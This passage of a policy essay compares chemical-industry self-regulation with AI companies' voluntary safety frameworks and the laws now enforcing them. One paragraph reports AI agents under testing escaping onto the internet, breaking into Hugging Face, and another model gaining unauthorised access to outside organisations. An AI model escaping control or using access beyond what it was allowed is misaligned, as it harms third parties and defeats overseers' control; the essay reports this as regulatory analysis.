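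The law may partly explain why members did better. Around the time the association wrote its codes, Congress was debating changes to the Clean Air Act that would make plants list their hazardous chemicals, work out what a catastrophic accident might look like and carry out a prevention plan. Coglianese and Nash (2006) note in *Management-Based Strategies* that these requirements have much in common with Responsible Care. They may have made the programme's safety codes cheaper to follow and riskier to ignore. But the laws alone can't explain the difference, because non-members had to obey them too.

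### How pollution and accidents could move in opposite directions

The two sets of results cover the same programme in the same years, but they can be reconciled. An accident hurts the company that causes it by lowering its share price, prompting lawsuits and raising its insurance premiums. Barnett and King found that the share price fell about 1.4% within five days of a typical accident, which injured three or four employees, and by a further 2.6% if an employee died. By contrast, a company might gain nothing by releasing less of several chemicals in the federal database, because the law did not restrict them.

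Preventing accidents can also be cheaper than cutting pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a company can make its plants safer largely by getting managers to pay attention, since workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting pollution usually means redesigning a production process or buying equipment to treat the waste. A programme that works by reminding chief executives about safety once a year might well prevent accidents without reducing pollution.

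Part of the difference may come from how accidents and toxic releases were measured. Employers must report a death or three hospital admissions, and these are hard to hide. Plants must also report their toxic releases, but they supply the figures themselves. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported more cautiously or more accurately than other companies and so looked dirtier than they were. If joining the programme led companies to count their releases more thoroughly, their reported pollution could rise without any change in their real pollution, which might account for some of the 15.9% increase. This explanation would only partly help the association, because the programme would still have failed to produce a visible reduction.

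### Investors stopped punishing the whole industry

Responsible Care was also meant to repair the industry's reputation, and at this it seems to have succeeded. Barnett and King collected newspaper reports of accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal and accidents in which nobody was hurt. For each of the remaining 92 accidents, they measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days, in a sample of 735 firms.

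Before Bhopal, an accident at one company lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. In the five years after Bhopal, the loss grew to about 1.1%. The loss became negligible once Responsible Care began.

Barnett and King tested whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal, and found that the number of days since the disaster did not explain the change. They also found that the protection depended on who had the accident. After the programme began, an accident at a member's plant did less harm to other companies, which is hard to explain by fading memories alone. Still, the evidence is thinner than 30,751 observations might suggest, because each accident supplies hundreds of them. Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal and about 17% from between Bhopal and the programme, so the comparison between periods depends on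 a small number of accidents.

Barnett and King think the programme worked mainly through communication. Its first code obliged companies to tell their neighbours about the risks of their plants. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. After visiting an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his earlier fears, because he had seen how much testing and monitoring went on. When accidents happened, the association helped coordinate a quick response from what its vice-president for Responsible Care called a "war room".

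None of this requires a company to pollute less. A plant tour can accurately show neighbours that a plant is safe, but it can also reassure them about one that hasn't improved. Neither neighbours nor investors had an independent inspector's report to compare it with.

Members were also no better protected than non-members from the effects of other companies' accidents, so a company could stay out of the programme and still enjoy the calmer market. This gave members a reason to leave, which might have caused the programme to collapse. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* examines ten years of industry data and concludes that firms took part to keep a generally useful institution alive, rather than for a benefit that only participants received. This makes most sense for the largest companies. King and Lenox give the example of DuPont, which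 had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that supporting the programme was worthwhile even if others took a free ride.

The largest AI companies also share a reputation, so they would have good reason to keep a joint programme going. The programme could calm the public for years without making anyone's models safer.

### Outside auditors arrive

By the late 1990s, industry leaders were publicly admitting that the programme's performance had been disappointing. Andrew King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Michael Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. When Lenox presented further findings in 2002, the association replied that it had replaced the old codes with "a modernized management system". It had also added a compulsory security programme with outside verification,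 according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Barnett and King report that the association's new leaders disciplined some members for lax behaviour.

In 2000 the association abolished its Public Advisory Panel, which had let outsiders examine the programme from the inside. A former member who served on the panel for seven years writes in Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics* that self-regulation can achieve part of what government regulation would, but leaves far too much room for abuse.

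From 2005, after fifteen years without outside checks, the programme required every member company to obtain certification from an independent auditor, as critics had been asking. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification became compulsory with the change at other American chemical plants, and allowed for the fact that companies choose whether to join. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions.

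Auditors can only hold a company to what it has promised. Responsible Care had never set an amount by which companies should cut their pollution, and moving to a management system did not necessarily change that. If auditors check that a company sets and reviews targets, a company with modest targets can pass. By contrast, the audited standard ISO 14001 improved plants' compliance with government rules, which set definite levels to meet.

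Certification may have had an undetected effect on emissions, and a result about emissions can't show whether it prevented accidents. But the finding should worry anyone who hopes to fix a vague promise about AI by hiring auditors. A laboratory could have an excellent procedure for deciding how much risk to accept, pass every audit of it, and still accept too much.

### A reputation is easier to protect than a river

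Self-regulation has worked well in some fisheries, where the people who make the rules depend on the fish and their own catches eventually shrink if they cheat. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies were instead protecting their industry's reputation. A company that polluted a river suffered only if the public noticed and blamed the industry, so the association could help its members by changing either public opinion or the companies' behavior. Without credible checks, changing public opinion was often cheaper.

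Nuclear operators also depended on a shared reputation, but they faced inspections and penalties. King and Lenox lean towards attributing the whole difference between the nuclear and chemical industries to these checks, while noting that the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition. Any of these factors could have made cooperation easier, and two industries are too few to separate their effects.

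King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who have no stake in the industry and know enough to judge individual companies. They suggest a government agency, independent certifiers, campaign groups or the press. Any of these would need data on what companies do. Even in the chemical industry, one of the most closely measured in America, researchers could test the pollution promise only because the law made plants report their toxic releases. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

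## AI companies' voluntary promises and their record, 2018 to early 2026

In 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, published a charter promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

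A promise like OpenAI's to drop out of a race could make the race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a leader that cuts safety to stay ahead of a close rival. The leader would have less reason to do so if the rival had promised to drop out. But nobody could rely on OpenAI's promise, because OpenAI alone would judge whether another project shared its values, took safety seriously and was close to success, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

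OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 left the promise out. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so broadly that nobody has the ring. His position differed from the charter's, which would have let one careful project finish first.

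### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and the White House announced in July 2024 that Apple had joined.

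The companies made eight commitments. They would red-team their own models (attack them to look for dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, and protect their unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The companies would also reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help people identify AI-generated content, publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

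The commitments covered fewer models than the publicity suggested. Those made by the first seven companies applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, they did not cover a new model that only matched its rivals. For the September group, the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the company's own best one. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

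The companies made these promises in parallel, but one promise involved cooperation. In the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, they promise to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum that month, and Amazon and Meta joined later.

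The Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025 is the clearest mutual promise from these years, and it was easy to make. A company that warns its rivals about a new way of tricking models into giving dangerous answers loses little and can expect useful warnings in return, so in the game described earlier, it would gain almost nothing by cheating. Members did not use the agreement to promise one another that they would slow down or hold back a model, a promise they could have gained by breaking.

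Governments also asked to test models before release, and four major developers agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. This promise was better than most because it specified an observable act and who would check it. But the UK's AI Safety Institute had no legal power to enforce it, and by late April 2024 three of the four developers had yet to give the institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

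### Promises to stop at a threshold

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) illustrates how the policy worked before the company rewrote it in 2026.

One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon. A model that reached it needed protections called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"), which had to make the model hard to misuse and its weights hard for criminals to steal. If Anthropic could not put these in place at once, it could use simpler measures that gave the same assurance. If that was not possible, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also "pause training" of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

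OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a "preparedness framework" (Axios, *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). Under it, OpenAI would rate each model's risks as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that risk was high or below. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

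These frameworks were much more precise than the White House commitments, but each company wrote its own tests, ran them and judged the results. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Policy changes needed approval from the board, which had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, but did not need its consent.

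In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its own safety policy in a few ways during the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, for example, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe. That seems believable, and few companies would have disclosed such lapses voluntarily. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The change may have been sensible, but a company bound by outside rules, such as a securities broker, can't extend its own reporting deadline after missing it.

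Governments then tried to spread these frameworks to the rest of the industry. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from outside America, including Mistral AI of France, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Elon Musk's xAI also signed, though it had not signed the White House commitments.

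Companies without a safety framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model at all" if they could not mitigate severe risks, as *Big AI companies sign safety pledge* (2024) reported. As written, this was the strongest promise of the period, and it covered many of the companies that could undercut one another.

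The commitments were still parallel promises. The companies signed the same text, but each would write its own framework, and none could hold another to its promise. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had led a major report on AI safety for the summit, welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that regulation would have to accompany them.

### What the audits found

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* tried to measure whether all 16 signatories had kept their commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that used the original wording, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each question if material it had published about itself up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked, and no point if the researchers found too little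 evidence.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points). Apple scored lowest, with 13% (four points), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Companies have good reasons not to tell thieves how they guard their most valuable asset, their model weights, so that last result is less alarming than it looks. Publishing reports was also only one of the eight commitments. Because scores depended on disclosure, a company with excellent security would have scored zero if it kept quiet, and could have scored full marks for describing well what it practised badly. Some of the companies hardly develop models at all, so they had few weights to protect. The study therefore measures how well companies showed that they had kept their promises,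 not whether they kept them. It also can't show whether they would have done the same without promising anything.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The Forum deserves little credit for this, because its members include the largest developers of frontier AI, which have the most safety work to write about. Two of the 30 questions also asked whether a company belonged to a forum for sharing information and whether that forum shared information about risks, so membership alone could add nearly 7 percentage points.

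The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It covers nine companies, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

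| | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Published a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The institute campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, so it is not a neutral judge. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A grade such as C+ also depends on how much the experts think a company should do. But some of the index's findings are facts that don't depend on anyone's standards.

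The last column of the table contains one of them. Mistral and Z.ai both signed the Seoul commitments, which gave them until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. Sixteen months after that deadline, neither had published one. The promise was easy to check, but the only consequence of breaking it seems to have been a bad grade. The UK government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has been updated only once since publication, in February 2025, to add more signatories.

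Companies that published frameworks met the literal terms of the Seoul promise, but the experts found serious gaps in those frameworks. Few of the thresholds are numerical, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can override their safety advisory committee. xAI has no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. The chemical industry's pollution code had a similar weakness.

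Outsiders also see little of what happens before a model reaches the public. Almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Employees could in theory report breaches, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The institute says it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth.

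### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to determine whether a company has broken such a promise. Google released the model, then its most capable, to the public on 25 March 2025, but did not publish a model card, the usual document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, until about three weeks later. Critics thought the first version had too little detail to be much use, and Google later published a fuller report.

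Google had promised the White House to report publicly on its models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests, and had made similar promises in Seoul. It defended its March release as "experimental", a stage at which it gathers feedback before making a model generally available. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

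The critics have the better argument, because a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model, and the public could use this model from the first day, whatever Google called it. But the commitments left enough room for Google to disagree, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The NASD, by contrast, required dealers to report a trade within 90 seconds, so lateness was not a matter of interpretation.

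### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Companies changed other promises before anyone could accuse them of breaking their word. In February 2025, OpenAI reported on its voluntary commitments for the summit in France and repeated its 2023 rule that it would release only models whose remaining risk was medium or below (OpenAI, 2025). Two months later, it replaced the framework containing that rule.

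The new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company sell a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards during development as well. The new rule replaces a rating on a fixed scale with a judgement about what is sufficient, though it isn't obviously weaker, since the old rule also allowed for safeguards. An internal group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and said it would deal with political manipulation through its other policies.

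The most controversial addition was an escape clause. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says "we may adjust our requirements" if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

The full text is more careful than that line. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this. It can then relax its safeguards only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly admits what it is doing, remains more protective than the rival, and shares information to show that it does. The public admission is a safeguard because it would at least let others see the change.

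The other conditions are weaker than they look. If a company only has to stay more protective than its rival, the least careful company in the industry sets the minimum standard for everyone who adopts such a clause. The condition about overall risk gets easier to satisfy as the rival gets more reckless. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a careless company raises the yearly chance of some disaster from 1% to 10%. A second company that relaxes its safeguards might add only half a percentage point. If six companies do the same, they add three points in total, yet each can reasonably call its own increase small.

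Rivals' behaviour affects OpenAI's ordinary decisions too. When the internal group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A rival's carelessness could therefore make a release look more acceptable without OpenAI invoking the escape clause, which it would have to announce.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

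Anthropic's policy also had an escape clause. A footnote in the May 2025 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the U.S. government to regulate. Its promise to pause was therefore already conditional, though many people took it to be absolute.

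In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It puts the more demanding safeguards in the second group, saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix explains how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. The table compares the two versions for the most powerful models.

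| Situation | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead and its safeguards aren't ready | Use equally good interim measures, or else withdraw the model and pause training | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All its leading rivals have strong safeguards | As above | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
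| The race is close and a leading rival lacks strong safeguards | As above, but may lower its safeguards if it admits the risk and lobbies for regulation | No promise to delay |

The bottom row describes the situation companies worry about most. Before 2026, Anthropic promised to pause unless it chose to use its footnote. It now promises to pause in a close race only if it has strong evidence that all its leading rivals are being careful too, and it concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know. An April 2026 update clarified that it can still choose to pause without having promised to. The appendix remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

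Anthropic also made new promises at the same time, in effect shifting its commitments from what it will do towards what it will disclose. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts will review an almost complete version and publish their criticisms. A later update gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the reviewers. Anthropic will also publish a list of safety goals and grade itself on them, though it calls these "public goals" rather than "hard commitments".

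According to the experts who graded the index, Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated, Google DeepMind by effectively voiding the pause commitments in its earlier framework and Meta by weakening its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

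### Is it pointless to hold back alone?

The companies' main defence is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one will take the lead. Anthropic argues in its new policy that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the company that stopped could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

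Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons when it announced the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had proved unclear in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it finished. The second reason was that one company alone might not be able to meet the highest safety levels. A report by RAND, a research organisation, had described security good enough to stop the most capable governments as "currently not possible".

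*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to commitments it could not later change.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them now think that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. They reply to the companies' defence by saying that everyone knew in 2023 that AI was a competitive business. A promise to be careful is useful only when a company has a reason to be careless, so a promise that lapses as soon as competition creates such a reason never bound anyone.

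Anthropic can fairly say that it didn't abandon its promise while it was being tested. It wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Changing the rules openly and in advance is more honest than quietly ignoring them later, but it also means that the promise was never tested.

The companies' defence is partly right about how races work. In the stag hunt described earlier, being careful is not worthwhile against a rival that is certain to rush, however afraid a company is. But no rival is certain to rush, and each company's guess about the others depends on what they say and do. When Anthropic announces that it will hold back only if everyone else does, its competitors have less reason to expect restraint from it. One of the index's experts said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks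 across the board".

The defence also works better for a mid-ranked company than for the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the most advanced system creates danger, a leader that pauses makes everyone safer even if its rival keeps going, at least until the rival catches up. Anthropic's new policy covers this case, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has a significant lead, and companies rarely feel their lead is comfortable.

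Whether or not Anthropic was wise to change its policy, the old one was not binding, because the company could rewrite it with a vote of its own board, and did. The change drew some criticism in the press, but there is little sign that customers minded, since by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was taking in more money than OpenAI. It also kept first place in the index. Anthropic lost only some of its reputation for keeping promises, whereas a company that breaks an INPO rule risks its insurance, and a broker expelled by FINRA can't trade.

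The new appendix may still be worth more than critics think. In a stag hunt, a company ought to promise to be careful if others are, and rivals may find that promise easier to believe than an unconditional one. But it would work only if other companies made the same promise and let somebody check that they were keeping it. OpenAI's clause is different because it covers how far the company may relax if a rival is careless, but not what it will do if its rivals are careful.

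### What the promises achieved

The promises did change some things inside the companies. Anthropic says that having to meet its own ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests about biology and chemistry. It put the standard into effect in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because staff who believe in a deadline can work to meet it even if no outsider enforces it. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to guard against theft by employees with direct access to its models' weights. It argued that few people were in a position to do this and that the main danger lay elsewhere.

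They also gave companies a common way to discuss when a model is too dangerous to release, which the industry lacked before 2023. Companies now talk about capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Leading companies routinely test their models for dangerous abilities, let some outsiders test them and publish much of what they find. Both audits described above would have been impossible without those publications.

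In the first half of 2026, companies held back some of their models. According to the Future of Life Institute, they judged certain systems too consequential to release without strong restrictions, including Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It is hard to know how much the frameworks influenced these decisions, because a company with such a model has other reasons to be careful, including the risk of lawsuits and the likely reaction of governments.

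Most of these achievements required fairly little of the companies. Anthropic wrote that it had been able to introduce its ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", but that this might not be true of higher levels. It rewrote the policy before reaching those levels. The companies generally kept their promises to test models and publish documents, though sometimes late, and weakened the promises that could have stopped them from competing. The testing and publishing have also lasted better because lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since written parts of them into law.

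## Laws and lawsuits that make AI companies' own safety promises enforceable

A legislature can make AI companies keep their safety promises by requiring each company to publish a safety plan and punishing any company that breaks its plan or lies about it. The legislature doesn't have to work out for itself how to make AI safe, and the company still writes much of the plan. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, on California's version: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

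The data-privacy scheme described earlier also punishes companies for breaking their own declarations, but joining it is voluntary, whereas large AI companies can't opt out of the laws in this table.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties fall on | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Almost the same group | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
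| Main documents | A public safety framework and a public report on each new model | Much as in California | A safety framework and model reports for the regulator, under a code of practice |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general and Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
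| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### California and New York

SB 53 was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them. The attorney general can seek a fine if the company "fails to comply with its own AI framework", in the words of a legislative analysis.

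Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. Another analysis for the California Legislature lists the changes, including a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and an exception for false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Companies no longer have to publish their assessments of the models they use internally, and instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Lawmakers also limited some kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause harm, so an AI system that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone may not count.

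SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes any important change within 30 days and gives its reasons. A company that would face a penalty for breaking a promise can therefore still withdraw it fairly easily.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that lawmakers had agreed to bring it closer to California's law by adopting the same revenue threshold and reducing the fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can enforce it yet.

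The main difference is that New York is creating a specialist office within its financial regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's power to write and enforce rules as broad. This power could matter more than the fines, because the regulator may not have to accept whatever a company puts in its plan.

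### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its own safety duties on companies that offer very powerful general-purpose models in the EU. They must test the models, reduce any serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet the Act's requirements, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign.

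Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, whereas Meta, which refused to sign, has to show this another way and can expect more questions. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But refusing doesn't give a company much more freedom. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed or to be complying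 with the code's three chapters in another way.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Office could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

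The first hard case concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office questioned both companies after deciding the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews reporting.

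Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is a likely difficulty because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. If the exemption applies, the EU may be unable to use its strongest powers against a company until the company tries to sell the model.

### What happens when a company skips a promised test

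Suppose a large AI company says in its published plan that it will test every new model for the ability to escape human control. In early 2027, it falls behind schedule and releases a model without running the test.

Before these laws, probably nothing would have happened. Outsiders might never have found out, and it was nobody's job to check. If the omission became public, the company could have changed its plan or said that the plan allowed flexibility. A prosecutor could in theory have argued that the plan deceived customers, but would have had to fit the case into a general consumer law. Mistral and Z.ai missed the deadline they had accepted in Seoul for publishing a safety framework, and the only visible consequence was a bad grade.

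In California the company would now have to summarise its risk assessments when it released the model. It could leave out the test, which critics could notice, or falsely claim to have run it, which would be a second violation. An employee who told the attorney general about a serious danger would be legally protected against retaliation. The attorney general could then sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York could bring a similar case, and the maximum penalty would be higher if the company had broken the law before.

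In the EU, it would matter less if a company hadn't promised to test its most powerful models, because the law requires it to. The AI Office could demand the test results and fine the company for giving misleading answers. It could also run its own evaluation of a model and restrict the model's sale until the company dealt with the risk.

A real dispute in California resembles this example. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, which is separate from the Preparedness Framework described earlier. Forlini reports that the SB 53 framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four areas, including loss of control, and assigning a risk tier from one to three for each area. The tier determines which safeguards the model needs. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the reports OpenAI published on its next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra in September,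 and accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explained how those practices met legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so it can't fully substitute for the promised tiers. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them. If so, the case would depend on exactly what OpenAI had promised to disclose. Before 2026, this dispute would have stayed between the company and its critics, as the one over Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Now a court could settle it, but only if the attorney general sues.

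The fine is the weakest part of the California law. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every 13 minutes. If the state catches one breach in four, a $1 million fine costs a company $250,000 per breach on average. If a new model raised OpenAI's revenue by 1%, delaying it by a day for one more test would cost about $1.1 million, so a company that cared only about money would skip the test. But the EU's maximum fine, 3% of a year's revenue, would be about $1.2 billion at OpenAI's third-quarter rate, or $300 million on average with the same chance of being caught.

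### Suing under older laws

States have also sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws that long predate AI. Florida sued first, in June 2026. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleged that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had hidden internal safety warnings and deceived users about ChatGPT's dangers, the Associated Press reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*.

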